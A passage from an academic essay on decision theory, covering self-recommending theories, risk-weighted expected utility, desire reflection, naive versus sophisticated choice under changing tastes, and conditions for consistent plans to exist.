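Risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed for people who care about risk in its own right, often fails the test. To evaluate an act, we start with the utility of its worst outcome, then add each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of getting at least the better outcome. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², the agent is averse to risk. In the blog post *Self-recommending decision theories*, Pettigrew works through an example with r(x) = x² and two problems, each with two equally likely states.

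| Problem | Act | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | K | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| First | L | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Second | M | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| Second | N | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

For example, K is worth 3 + (½)² × (6 − 3) = 3.75. The theory selects K in the first problem and M in the second.

Now suppose the agent has to choose a theory before it knows which problem it will face. The problems are equally likely, and the states are independent of them. With the risk-weighted theory, the agent will get 3, 4, 6 or 19, each with probability ¼. With a rival rule that selects L and N, it will get 2, 7, 8 or 9. By the risk-weighted theory's own method, the two are worth:

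Risk-weighted theory: 3 + (¾)² × 1 + (½)² × 2 + (¼)² × 13 = 4.875

Rival rule: 2 + (¾)² × 5 + (½)² × 1 + (¼)² × 1 = 5.125

The rival scores higher, although it contradicts the theory in both problems. This happens because r squares the probabilities. Within the second problem, the chance of getting 19 is ½, which has a weight of ¼. Before the agent knows which problem it faces, the chance is ¼, which has a weight of only 1/16. The prize that made M attractive therefore counts for much less when the agent is choosing a theory. The calculation doesn't favour expected utility theory, however, because an agent using that theory would choose L and M, which the risk-weighted method values at about 4.81.

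Pettigrew accepts that it would be unfair to condemn a theory for one pair of problems, so he considers an agent who thinks that every problem with two acts, two states and utilities between 0 and 1 is equally likely. He calculates that if this agent has r(x) = x², it would do better, by its own standards, to use an exponent between about 1.2 and 2. He tested exponents from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 2, and in each case the agent would prefer a different exponent. He has not proved that every form of risk-weighting fails, and the preferred alternative is not always closer to risk neutrality. For example, if an agent with an exponent of 2 knows it will be offered a bet but not at what price, then on some assumptions about the price it would prefer an exponent of 2.1, which is more averse to risk.

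### Objections to the demand

Passing Pettigrew's test shows little on its own, because a theory that permits everything passes by permitting its own use. Maximin also passes if the agent might face a problem in which every act could bring the lowest possible utility, because every theory then has the same worst case. Pettigrew accepts this and uses the test only to eliminate theories.

One might object that failing the test also shows little, since the correct theory could be so complicated that people would do better with a simpler one. Pettigrew replies that his test concerns ideal agents, who always pick an act that their theory permits.

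A footnote in MacIntosh's *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001) raises another objection, which he credits to a referee. A theory of reasons may be true even if it implies that we should accept a different theory. MacIntosh discusses a case of nuclear deterrence from Gregory Kavka. A leader wants to minimise harm but can deter an attack only by sincerely wanting to retaliate, because the enemy would detect a bluff. The leader's aim gives them a reason to acquire a different one, but this doesn't seem to show that the original aim was mistaken. The objection is good when adopting a theory has effects of its own, but in Pettigrew's model it has none, because the utility of using a theory is just the utility of the act it selects.

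A defender of risk-weighted theory can better reply that selecting L and N is the best policy before the agent knows which problem it will face, and that K is the best act after it learns that it faces the first. On this view, both verdicts are correct for the information available at the time, and nothing guarantees that they will match. Pettigrew presents his test as having an advantage over money-pump arguments because it needs only one decision problem, while they need a series. Some philosophers see nothing irrational in a series of selves that together lose money. But Pettigrew's agent chooses a theory at one time and an act at another, so his test also assumes that an agent's choices at different times should fit together.

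### The test with changing utilities

The proof that expected utility theory recommends itself relies on the agent choosing a theory by the same utilities that it will later use to choose acts, but the saver's utilities change in between. Under the procedure "maximise present utility", each self goes by its own utilities, so the first self has to rank procedures by U₁. If both selves follow "maximise present utility", the first self signs the deed and gets 6. If both follow "always maximise U₁", the first self waits, the second gives the money away, and the first gets 10. So "maximise present utility" is not self-recommending, because the first self would prefer its successor to maximise U₁. It does pass this test when the second self applies it, since that self can't improve on keeping the money.

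This result assumes that "always maximise U₁" is available, meaning that the second self would follow it. If the first self considers only procedures that the second self will carry out willingly, the second self keeps the money under all of them. Signing for 6 is then the best the first self can do, and "maximise present utility" passes.

MacIntosh proposes a similar test for values, which a value passes if holding it serves that value. Most values pass, because someone who wants a thing is more likely to bring it about. But a man who wants to attract women may do better to lose that desire if it makes him look unattractive. MacIntosh also considers values that inevitably change as a person matures. If the person had a choice, it would be irrational to trade the old value for the new one, because that would make the old value less likely to be satisfied. Since they have no choice, they should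 act on the old value while they have it and on the new one afterwards.

On this view, the present self treats the values it expects to have later as facts to plan around, and they have no authority over it. Someone who most wants a demanding career, but expects that a later desire for children would ruin it, should train for a less demanding one. The first self in the saver's case should sign, though the second will wish it hadn't, and neither self is irrational. MacIntosh can accept that "maximise present utility" is not self-recommending, because he asks only that each self serve its own values.

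"Always maximise U₁" passes the test. An agent who applies it ranks procedures by U₁, and no procedure can do better by U₁ than one that has every self maximise U₁. The same argument works for any other fixed utility, so "always maximise U₂" and "always maximise the number of umbrellas you own" also pass. Passing is therefore not enough to make a procedure worth adopting. Ruling out utilities that no self holds would eliminate the umbrella procedure, but it would leave the procedures for U₁ and U₂, which require opposite choices about the money.

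### When later utilities deserve trust

The first self may sometimes have reason to trust its successor's utilities more than its own, though so far it has treated them as a nuisance. Suppose a woman can commit now to a year abroad (A), or wait and choose later between A and staying at home (B). She now values A at 1 and B at 0. Later she will value A at either 4 or −2, with equal probability, and B still at 0. If she waits, she will go abroad in the first case and stay at home in the second.

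Whether she should leave the choice open depends on why her utilities will change. If they will change because she visits the place and finds out what a year there would be worth, she should defer to her later utilities. Leaving the choice open is then worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, and committing to A is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1, so she should wait. If her later utilities will depend only on which advertisements she happens to see, and this is mere drift, she has no reason to give up her present utilities. A is worth 1 to her now, and she will choose it in only half of the cases, so leaving the choice open is worth 0.5. Committing to A is worth 1, so she should commit.

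She may not know whether the change deserves deference or is drift. If her credence that it deserves deference is c, leaving the choice open is worth 2c + 0.5(1 − c), or 0.5 + 1.5c. She should wait if c is greater than one third.

Deference also changes how procedures fare under the four standards. If she defers, her favourite plan is to go abroad if A turns out to be worth 4 and stay at home if it turns out to be worth −2. Her later self will favour the same plan either way, so a procedure that yields it is optimal for every self. "Maximise present utility" is such a procedure. It also recommends itself, since it is worth 2 to her, while always maximising the utilities she has now is worth only 1. If the change is drift, her present self wants to go abroad in either case, but her later self may want to stay at home. Their favourite plans then differ, so no procedure can be optimal for both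 selves.

Gaining information is the clearest ground for deference, though it may not be the only one. Spohn thinks education can also move a person to a better standpoint, and mentions that people's preferences among wines develop as they learn to taste them. If the learner only discovers which wines they enjoy, this is much like the visit abroad. But if training gives them new standards, the change may be basic, and they need some other reason to regard the new standards as better.

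### Desire reflection

The average of 4 and −2 is 1, so the expected later value of going abroad equals its present value. Arntzenius calls this kind of match *desire reflection*:

D₁(X) = E₁(D₂(X))

Here D₁ and D₂ are the present and later desirability of an option X, and E₁ is an average weighted by the agent's present credences. The principle is modelled on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle for beliefs, that your present credence in a claim should equal the credence you expect to have later. Arntzenius sees desire reflection as a version of the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions.

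Arntzenius supports it with a money pump. Suppose a stall outside your door will give you orange juice in two days. Today you would pay 10 cents to change the order to coffee, but tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change it back. You would have spent 20 cents to get the juice you were going to get anyway. He admits that someone who foresees this can refuse the first trade, but he still finds such a pattern of desires worrying.

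The zero and unit of each self's scale are arbitrary, so he requires only that the equation hold under some permissible choice of scales. The saver still violates the principle. The first self prefers giving to keeping, and the second will certainly prefer keeping to giving, so no permissible choice of scales can make the expected later values match the present ones.

The woman deciding about a year abroad satisfies desire reflection whether she will learn something or her preferences will merely drift. But she should wait if she will learn something and commit now if her preferences will merely drift. So a match between her current utilities and the average of her expected later ones is not enough to show that the later ones deserve trust.

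Schwarz (2008), in *Desire Reflection*, defends a version of the principle that does separate the two cases:

D₁(X | D₂(X) = x) = x

You should already value X at x on the supposition that you will later value it at x. If the woman expects to learn about the place, then supposing that she will value a year there at 4 is a reason to value it at 4 now. If she expects her preferences only to drift, the year is still worth 1 to her on that supposition. Schwarz thinks the principle is reasonable only when the change will come from relevant evidence rather than, say, a knock on the head.

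He also argues that a rational person's averages need not match. Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without a ticket, she can win only through an administrative error, which has a probability of 0.0001. She buys one. Later she forgets whether she bought a ticket and learns whether she has won. Whether or not she has won, she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket, because she would then have kept her dollar. She can foresee this, though buying the ticket was clearly right. Schwarz's conditional version still holds for Mary. If she didn't buy a ticket and will later value not having bought one at $1,000, she must have won for free, and she already values that at $1,000.

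Arntzenius himself needs only the weaker principle that new evidence alone should never make someone violate desire reflection, which he uses to criticise evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows that theory prefers to take one box, but knows that once she sees what the boxes contain, she will prefer to have taken both. To support the principle, he imagines a friend who has the same utilities and initial beliefs as you but has since learned more. The friend is not allowed to share the information but can tell you what to do, and you should surely take the advice. A better-informed later self is like that friend. But the argument depends on the shared utilities, so it gives the first self in the saver's case no reason to listen to the second.

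### Strategies for changed decision situations

Spohn builds the difference between deference and drift into a general theory of planning. Spohn thinks a strategy should specify an act for each decision situation the agent may be in, including what the agent will then believe and want. On the standard account, a strategy specifies an act for each external situation, as a chess strategy specifies a move for each position on the board. In Spohn's theory, the agent also judges whether each decision situation would give it a superior standpoint, an inferior one, or neither.

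The agent then uses two sets of utilities. It predicts its later acts by the utilities it will have at the time, because it will act on those. But it evaluates those acts from the standpoint it would reach if it underwent all the changes for the better that are open to it and avoided all the changes for the worse.

Spohn's example is a guest who can drive to a dinner party in the country or take a taxi, and who expects to get drunk there. Taking taxis both ways is worth −40. If he drives there, he will be drunk when he chooses how to get home. He will then value driving home at −5 and a taxi at −30, so he will drive. While sober, he values driving home drunk at −50 because of the police and the risk of an accident. He should therefore take a taxi to the party, since −40 is better than −50. If he relied on his drunken evaluation, he would compare −40 with −5 and drive. His favourite plan is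 to drive there and take a taxi home, which is worth −30, but he knows he won't carry it out. Drink distorts his view of the risks, not his basic preferences, but Spohn applies the same method to changes in utility.

For the year abroad, the method again values leaving the choice open at 2 if the woman's later standpoint will be superior and 0.5 if it will be inferior. To calculate these values, she needs a common zero and unit for her utilities at different times, as Spohn acknowledges. The consistency constraint doesn't require a common scale, because each self can work out its best act on its own scale.

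Spohn takes superiority as a basic notion and leaves the agent to judge it. For beliefs, he argues that a change for the better must satisfy van Fraassen's principle, but that a change may also satisfy it by accident. The change is for the better because the agent expects to learn about the world. He has no comparable account for utilities, though he observes that people tend to distrust changes that others force on them and to welcome those that they start or knowingly allow. He suggests that this is why advertisers try to keep their influence unnoticed.

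The saver's decision depends on how the first self regards the change. If it sees losing its charitable ideals as a change for the worse, it values waiting at 0, because it expects the second self to keep the money, and it signs the deed, which it values at 6. But Spohn thinks it is reasonable to see changes due to ageing as neither better nor worse, and that an agent should judge its situation after such a change by the utilities it will have then. On that view, waiting is worth 10 and signing −1, so the first self should wait and let the second keep everything. This seems to favour the later self too much, because if neither standpoint is superior, the first self has no more reason to adopt the second's utilities than to keep its own.

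## Plans that later selves will carry out

Spohn's agent predicts each later self's choices from the utilities that self will have, and Robert Strotz had already built a theory of planning on such predictions. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagines a consumer with a fixed stock to spend over several years. At each date, the consumer weights the satisfactions of other dates by how far away they are. Strotz asks whether the consumer will keep to the spending plan he liked best at the start if he is free to reconsider it and everything turns out as he expected.

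He can count on keeping to his plan only if he discounts at a constant rate, which means that the weight of a satisfaction n years away is λ(n) = kⁿ for some constant k. The weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is then k, whether he judges in 1956 or in 1957, so in 1957 he will confirm the division between the two years that he chose in 1956. With any other pattern, the relative weights shift as time passes. For example, the agent from the first section divides a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Today that agent gives day thirteen 79% of the weight of day ten, but when day ten comes, only 25%.

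Strotz thinks that a consumer who doesn't foresee such shifts will typically become a spendthrift. He adopts whichever plan looks best, follows it until he next reconsiders, and then replaces it. This is called naive choice. A consumer who foresees the shifts can bind himself in advance, if he has the means. Otherwise he can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz calls this consistent planning, and the economist Peter Hammond later renamed it sophisticated choice.

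The naive saver's favourite plan is to wait and later give everything away, so the first self waits. The second self then keeps the money, and the first gets 0, its worst outcome. The sophisticated saver foresees this and follows the step-wise stable plan from the previous section, signing the deed, which gives the first self 6 and the second −1. This is much better for the first self than naive choice, but much worse for the second, which a naive predecessor would have left free to keep everything. Both selves would still prefer the free gift or the split.

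### Backward induction

The saver's problem has only two dates, but the same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, works for any problem with finitely many dates and options.

1. Find every point of choice that has no further choices after it. At each one, select the act that the self choosing there likes best.
2. Move back to a point whose later choices already have selected acts. Each act open there now leads to a known outcome, or to known chances of several outcomes. Select the act with the highest expected utility for the self choosing there.
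3. Repeat step 2 until the first point of choice has a selected act.

The method ends because there are only finitely many points, and it can always select an act because a finite set of acts includes one that is at least as good as the rest. Every plan it produces is step-wise stable. When the method reaches a point h, the plan p for all later points is already in place, so each act a open at h has a definite value V_i(a + p | h) for the self i that chooses there. The method selects an act with the highest value, so V_i(p | h) ≥ V_i(a + p | h) for every a, as step-wise stability requires. Conversely, the method can produce any step-wise stable plan, because the plan's act at each point is one that the method could have selected.

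If the agent's utilities never changed, backward induction would find the plan that is best overall. When utilities change, it finds a plan that no self wants to abandon at its own turn, which may be much worse than the best overall. Like Spohn's consistency constraint, the method needs no common scale, and an agent who is unsure what it will want later can treat its later utilities as chance outcomes and add a branch for each. However, it requires finitely many options and a last date, because a self with infinitely many options may have no best act, and without a last date the induction has no starting point.

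### Indifferent selves

If every self always has a single best act, backward induction yields exactly one plan. Otherwise it may yield several, and an earlier self may strongly prefer that its successors follow one rather than another. In one variant of the saver's problem, the second self values splitting and keeping everything equally, at 10. If the first self waits, it gets 7 when the second self splits and 0 when the second self keeps everything.

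Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, resolve such ties in favour of the self that makes the plan. In their model of finite problems, the agent collects the plans that each later self would be willing to carry out, then picks the one it likes best at the outset. This fits Strotz's description of the best plan among those the agent will follow. Under this rule, the first self waits and the second self splits.

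But we can know exactly what someone wants and still not know what they will do when they are indifferent. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, therefore treats correct foresight and the tie-breaking rule as separate assumptions. A first self that assumes only correct foresight might think its successor equally likely to split the money or keep it. Waiting would then be worth 3.5, and the first self should sign. The saver's choice under the favourable rule is also sensitive to small changes in value. If the second self valued splitting at 9.99 instead of 10, it would keep the money, and the first self should sign.

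### The selves as players

Strotz writes that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari developed this idea in 1973 by treating the agent at each date as a separate player in a game. Gul and Pesendorfer explain that Peleg and Yaari looked for Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

A Nash equilibrium need not be step-wise stable, because it does not constrain what players would do at points the game never reaches. Suppose both of the saver's selves valued the split at 11, and the second self could also burn the money, which both would value at −5. One Nash equilibrium is for the first self to sign, while the second plans to burn the money if the first waits. The first self would lose by waiting, and the second would gain nothing from a different plan because it never has to act on this one. Yet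 if the first self did wait, the second would split the money. Backward induction excludes this equilibrium because it settles the second self's choice first.

Siniscalchi objects that treating one person as several players doesn't explain what it means for an individual to adopt consistent planning, and that it gives little guidance on policy. He starts instead from a person's initial preferences over whole decision problems, including problems that leave some choices for later. Suppose the saver's first self could decide which options to leave the second self. It would most like to leave only the option of giving. If it is indifferent between leaving all three options and leaving only the option of keeping, we can infer that it expects the second self to keep the money. An observer can thus infer the first self's forecast from its present preferences, and can identify a consistent planner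 without supposing that there are several agents.

Gul and Pesendorfer take a similar approach, and they raise the question of whether commitment makes the later self worse off, which such observations can't settle. A consumer might put money into an account that they cannot touch for a year. On Strotz's interpretation, the earlier self gains and the later self, who would have liked to spend the money, loses. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that the consumer may instead have the same ranking throughout: locking the money away is best, spending it is second best, and having it within reach but resisting is worst, because resisting is so unpleasant. Both interpretations predict the same behaviour, but on the second the later self is glad that the money is out of reach.

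This matters for ratification because we can't tell whether someone's later self would endorse a deed like the saver's just from the fact that they signed it. We know from the stated utilities that the saver's later self would not. For a real person who avoids temptation, we would need other evidence, such as what they say about it later.

### A task with four dates

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin use an example to show what foresight can do over a longer sequence of choices. Someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the losses from missing them are 3, 5, 8 and 13. On each Saturday, the person counts that day's loss in full and later losses at half. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it, so we can ignore it.

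| Date | Cost of acting now | Naive forecast if they wait | Naive choice | Sophisticated forecast if they wait | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Act on date 2, at 2.5 | Wait | Act on date 2, at 2.5 | Wait |
| 2 | 5 | Act on date 3, at 4 | Wait | Act on date 4, at 6.5 | Act |
| 3 | 8 | Act on date 4, at 6.5 | Wait | Act on date 4, at 6.5 | Wait |
| 4 | 13 | None | Act | None | Act |

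The naive person always means to write the report the following Saturday and ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated person works backwards. On the third date they would wait, because the loss from waiting (6.5) is less than the loss from acting (8). Waiting on the second date therefore means acting on the fourth, so they act on the second. Knowing this, they wait on the first date, and end up missing a film worth 5. Someone who weighted all dates equally would have acted on the first date and missed a film worth 3.

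Foresight helps here, but O'Donoghue and Rabin show that it can also do harm. Suppose the person has no report to write but has a free ticket for one of the four films, which they value at 3, 5, 8 and 13. The naive person expects to wait for the last film and skips the first two, but on the third date they prefer 8 now to half of 13 and use the ticket. The sophisticated person foresees giving in on the third date, so on the second date they would compare 5 now with half of 8 and use the ticket. They foresee this too, so on the first date they compare 3 now with half of 5 and see the worst film. Even from the first date, the film that the naive person sees is worth 4, which is more than the 3 that the sophisticated person gets.

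O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in tasks of this kind the sophisticated person never acts later than the naive one. If the burden is immediate and the reward comes later, acting sooner protects against endless delay. If the reward is immediate, acting sooner can mean taking it too early. Even a slight bias towards the present can then greatly harm sophisticated people, whereas when the burden is immediate, it is naive people who risk heavy losses.

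### When naive and sophisticated choice agree

Hammond investigated when foresight makes no difference, using the example of a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out the example with three outcomes: taking the drug while it is harmless and then stopping (a), becoming an addict (b), and never starting (c). At the outset, the person ranks them a, c, b, from best to worst. But anyone who starts will become addicted and then prefer b to a. A naive person starts, intending to stop, and ends up with b, whereas a sophisticated person foresees the addiction and never starts.

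Hammond calls such a case essentially inconsistent, because the preference between a and b reverses and a person who had anticipated the reversal would have chosen differently at the start. Foreseeing the reversal would not change the first choice if the person ranked c above both a and b, in which case they would choose c, or below both, in which case they would start. We can call tastes *essentially consistent* if they contain no reversal that would have changed an earlier choice had the agent foreseen it.

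Hammond's main result in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) is that, under certain special assumptions, naive and sophisticated choice are coherent if and only if they coincide, and this happens when tastes are essentially consistent (abstract, University of Warwick, *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* page). Choices are coherent in this sense if they correspond to a preference relation, so that a single ranking of the outcomes could explain them all.

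The saver's tastes are essentially inconsistent, with giving, keeping and the deed in place of a, b and c, and neither naive nor sophisticated choice is coherent. If the second self could only keep the money, a naive first self would sign the deed, choosing 6 over 0. When the second self can also give, the naive first self waits, and the second self keeps the money. No single ranking puts the deed above keeping when those are the only options but selects keeping when giving is added. A sophisticated first self would wait if the second self could only give, and the outcome would be the gift. When the second self can also keep the money, the sophisticated first self signs the deed, so adding an option that the saver never ends up with changes the outcome from the gift to the deed.

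Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, study consumers who divide a budget over three periods. They start from an observation by the economist Robert Pollak, who noticed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated choice coincide for certain logarithmic utilities even though the consumer revises the plan. For example, suppose someone has 12 units to spend, values spending c in a period at ln c, and counts later periods at half. The first self maximises

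ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃,

and its best plan is to spend 6, 3 and 3. In the second period the weights are 1 and ½, so the naive consumer divides the remaining 6 units into 4 and 2. The sophisticated consumer knows from the start that its successor will spend two-thirds of whatever is left. If the first self leaves W units, its utility is

ln c₁ + ½ ln(2W/3) + ½ ln(W/3) = ln c₁ + ln W + a constant.

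This is highest when c₁ and W are equal, so the first self again spends 6, and the path is 6, 4 and 2. The successor's different tastes affect only the constant, so foreseeing them gives the first self no reason to save more or less.

Selden and Wei call such a path effectively consistent. Naive and sophisticated choice agree on it at all prices and incomes, and a consumer with one unchanging utility would follow it too. In the example, ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃ is such a utility. They give two conditions, each of which guarantees effective consistency. The first is that the two selves' utilities have the forms

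U₁ = f₁(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃) and U₂ = f₂(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃),

with the same function g. First-period spending then scales later consumption up or down in the same way for both selves, and the best amount to spend depends only on g, the first period's price and the budget. The logarithmic example fits this form with g(c₁) = c₁. The second condition requires quasilinear utilities, in which one good adds to utility at a constant rate.

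These results are consistent with Hammond's, even though the consumer's tastes change in a way that upsets the original plan. Selden and Wei consider only choices from ordinary budgets, and the agreement between naive and sophisticated choice can break down if we offer the same consumer other options. Suppose the first self could either lock in a path of 5, 4 and 3, or spend 6 and leave the rest to its successor. By the first self's utilities, the path 6, 3, 3 is worth about 2.89, the locked path 2.85, and the path 6, 4, 2 only 2.83. The successor prefers to continue with 4 and 2 rather than 3 and 3. This is the addict's problem again. A naive first self would spend 6, expecting its successor to spend 3, but a sophisticated one would lock in the path of 5, 4 and 3.

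### Whether sophisticated choice is self-defeating

The locked path is better than 6, 4, 2 for every self, since it also gives the second self more to look forward to and the third self more to spend. But without a lock, the sophisticated consumer ends up with 6, 4, 2. The saver pays for a deed even though both selves would prefer a split. Critics of sophisticated choice think cases like these show that it is self-defeating.

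The charge is clearest in an example from *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). Someone on a coffee break would like to watch one episode of a series and then go back to work. They know that after one episode they will want a second, and that afterwards they will wish they had stopped at one. If they follow sophisticated choice, they watch none, because they expect that starting would lead to two episodes and they prefer none to two. Yet before, during and after the break, they prefer one episode to none. They give up an episode to avoid watching two, when they could also have avoided that by stopping after one.

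The usual reply is that the better outcome was never available. At the start of the break, the person can choose whether to watch the first episode but not whether to stop after it. The saver's first self can sign or wait, but it can't make its successor split the money. Each of them makes the best choice open to them given what the later self will do, and naive choice would have left them worse off by their present preferences. An act isn't wrong just because someone else could have brought about something better by acting differently.

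The critic can answer that the "someone else" is the same person, who might have used a different procedure throughout. But it is hard to say which procedure would have served that person best, because before the break it is one that stops after the first episode, and after that episode it is one that goes on to the second. All the selves agree that one episode is better than none, but when the time comes to act on that agreement, watching none is no longer possible and the self in charge prefers two episodes to one. The saver's selves are in the same position, because once the first self has waited, the deed is no longer an option and the second self prefers to keep everything.

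The reply therefore defends the first self's act better than it defends the procedure. Sophisticated choice combines a forecast of what later selves will do with the assumption that each will maximise its own present utility. Using a forecast is hard to fault, since an agent who ignores a reliable one risks ending up like the naive saver. The assumption makes the forecast so bleak. If the first self had good reason to be more than six-sevenths confident that its successor would split the money, the same foresight would lead it to wait. Whether the first self could have such a reason depends on whether a later self can carry out a resolution that goes against its present utilities.

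## When a consistent plan exists in larger problems

Backward induction always yields a step-wise stable plan when the agent has finitely many options and a last date, but many ordinary problems have infinitely many options or no last date. A saver can put aside any fraction of an income, a smoker can quit on any future day, and an investor can sell at any moment. Such problems may have no plan that every self would carry out, and even when one exists, an agent who works backwards may not find it.

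### A tie that leaves no best act

An invented example with two selves shows what can go wrong. The first self picks a number x between 0 and 1. The second self sees x and then picks y, which can only be 0 or 1. Their utilities are

U₁ = y(1 − x) and U₂ = y(x − ½).

The second self picks 1 if x is above ½ and 0 if x is below it. The first self therefore gets 1 − x above ½ and nothing below, so it wants the smallest x at which the second self still picks 1. At exactly ½, the second self is indifferent. If it would pick 1 there, the first self's best act is x = ½, which is worth ½. If it would pick 0, the first self has no best act, because for any x above ½ there is a better one closer to ½. For example, 0.51 is worth 0.49, but 0.501 is worth 0.499. There is still no best act if the second self tosses a coin at the tie, because x = ½ would then be worth only ¼.

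In a finite problem, how a later self breaks ties affects which plan the agent ends up with, but here it also determines whether backward induction yields a plan at all. The problem has one step-wise stable plan, in which the first self picks ½ and the second picks 1 whenever x is at least ½. An agent who assumes that the second self will pick 0 at the tie cannot find this plan.

The practical loss is tiny, since a first self that settles for 0.501 gives up a thousandth of a unit. If x had to be a whole number of hundredths, 0.51 would be best. The example is also easy to repair. Only one earlier self cares how the second self breaks the tie, so we can have the second self break it the way that earlier self prefers.

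### Ties over which earlier selves disagree

In longer problems, two earlier selves may want the same tie broken in opposite ways. Peleg and Yaari found examples of this, and Gul and Pesendorfer give a version with four periods. Each self counts its own consumption in full and all later consumption at half.

1. The first self picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ.
2. The second self consumes either 1 or 0.4. If it consumes 0.4, the third and fourth selves each get 1.
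3. If the second self consumed 1, the third self can consume γ and leave nothing, or consume nothing and leave 1 for the fourth self.

The third self values leaving 1 at ½, so it takes γ if γ is above ½ and waits if γ is below ½. The second self values consuming 0.4 at 0.4 + ½ × 2 = 1.4. It values consuming 1 at 1.5 if the third self will wait, but at only 1 + γ/2 if the third self will take γ. So when γ is between ½ and 0.8, the second self consumes 0.4, and the first self gets 2.2 − γ. When γ is below ½, the second self consumes 1, and the first self gets 2 − γ, which is at most 1.6. The first self can get as close as it likes to 1.7 by choosing γ just above ½.

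At exactly ½, the first self wants the third to take γ, because the second self will then consume 0.4 and the first will get the full 1.7. The second self wants the third to wait, because the second can then consume 1 and get 1.5. Gul and Pesendorfer apply Strotz's rule to several periods by working backwards, so the second self's preference settles the tie before the first self's is considered. Choosing ½ is then worth only 1.5 to the first self, and the first self has no best act. There is a step-wise stable plan, in which the third self takes γ at the tie, but no revision-proof one.

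A different rule for ties would work here but fail in other problems. In an invented companion problem, the first self consumes γ instead of 1 − γ, with γ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second self can only consume 1. The first self gets 1 + γ if the third self waits and ½ + 1.5γ if it takes γ. The first self can approach 1.5 from below but can reach it only if the third self is certain to wait at the tie. In the original problem, the first self can reach 1.7 only if the third self has at least a 40% chance of taking γ at the tie. In both problems, the third self reaches the tie after consumption of ½ and then 1 and has the same options there, so no rule that considers only past consumption and present options can satisfy both requirements.

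Peleg and Yaari's remedy lets each self's behaviour also depend on the decision problems the agent faced earlier. The third self can then take γ if its predecessor had the option of consuming 0.4, and wait if its predecessor had no choice. A procedure can do this, since it may use the agent's whole history. But the third self would be choosing based on options that no longer exist and don't affect its utility. Gul and Pesendorfer add that such behaviour is often discontinuous, so a slight change in the problem can change the agent's choices abruptly. Economists usually model consumption as continuous so that they can use calculus, and the discontinuity removes much of that benefit.

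Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if the agent may face any closed set of options, Strotz's rule can give an answer in every problem only if there are at most three periods. They assume that every self's utility is continuous and increases with consumption at each date, and that the selves agree about how best to continue once present consumption is fixed. They also assume a *local preference for commitment*, meaning that near any path of consumption there are two others that one self and its successor rank in opposite orders. Someone who applies an extra discount to everything after the present satisfies all these conditions.

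Each assumption helps construct a problem where the rule fails. Continuity lets us adjust an option until a later self is exactly indifferent, and the local preference for commitment ensures that earlier selves disagree even when the stakes are small. The freedom to choose the options lets us combine the two in a single problem. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a particular savings problem has no solution. In 2001, for example, Harris and Laibson identified a restricted class of problems in which well-behaved plans exist.

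### Conditions that guarantee a stable plan

If we ask only for step-wise stability and let selves use the whole history, the prospects are better. Economists call the corresponding equilibrium among the selves a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, and Goldman (1980), in *Consistent Plans*, gives sufficient conditions for one to exist. Harris (1985), in *Existence and Characterization of Perfect Equilibrium in Games of Perfect Information*, proves a theorem for games in which players see all earlier moves. It has three conditions:

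- The set of possible histories is compact. Roughly, this means that a sequence of histories cannot approach a limit that the agent is unable to reach.
- Utilities are continuous, so similar histories have similar values.
- The available acts depend on the history in a *lower hemicontinuous* way. Any act that is open after one history has close counterparts after all sufficiently similar histories.

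The two-self example satisfies all three conditions and has a stable plan. Small changes to it show why the conditions matter. If x had to be strictly greater than ½, the set of histories would not be compact, and the first self would have no best act. Suppose instead that x could be ½, but that the second self had a third option at exactly that point, worth 1 to itself and −1 to the first self. No similar option would exist at nearby values of x, so the first self would again want to get ever closer to ½ without reaching it.

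Harris proves that an equilibrium exists by constructing a set of histories that contains exactly the equilibrium paths. The proof therefore also characterises what the agent might do.

If chance moves occur between the players' choices, there may be no equilibrium in which players never randomise, even when only one player moves at a time. Robson, Harris and Reny (1995), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, start from a simple game with no subgame-perfect equilibrium (the game-theoretic counterpart of a step-wise stable plan). They show that an equilibrium exists in this game, and in a large class of others, if the players can observe a public random signal. A single agent could toss a coin and write down the result, so that indifferent later selves could coordinate their choices by consulting the record.

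### Smoothing out the tie

In *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, Bernheim and Ray (1986) study plans that depend on the past only through its effect on present circumstances, such as how much capital remains. These plans are simpler than Peleg and Yaari's, but they do not always exist. Bernheim and Ray show that in problems with a finite horizon, even a small amount of smooth uncertainty about production guarantees that such a plan exists.

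The two-self example suggests why. Suppose the first self aims at x, but the result is equally likely to land anywhere within 0.01 of x, and both selves' utilities depend on where it lands. The chance of landing exactly on ½ is zero, so how the second self breaks the tie there no longer matters. The first self's expected utility changes gradually as x passes ½, because the second self becomes steadily more likely to pick 1. The first self does best by aiming at 0.51, the lowest aim that ensures the result won't fall below ½, which gives it an expected utility of 0.49.

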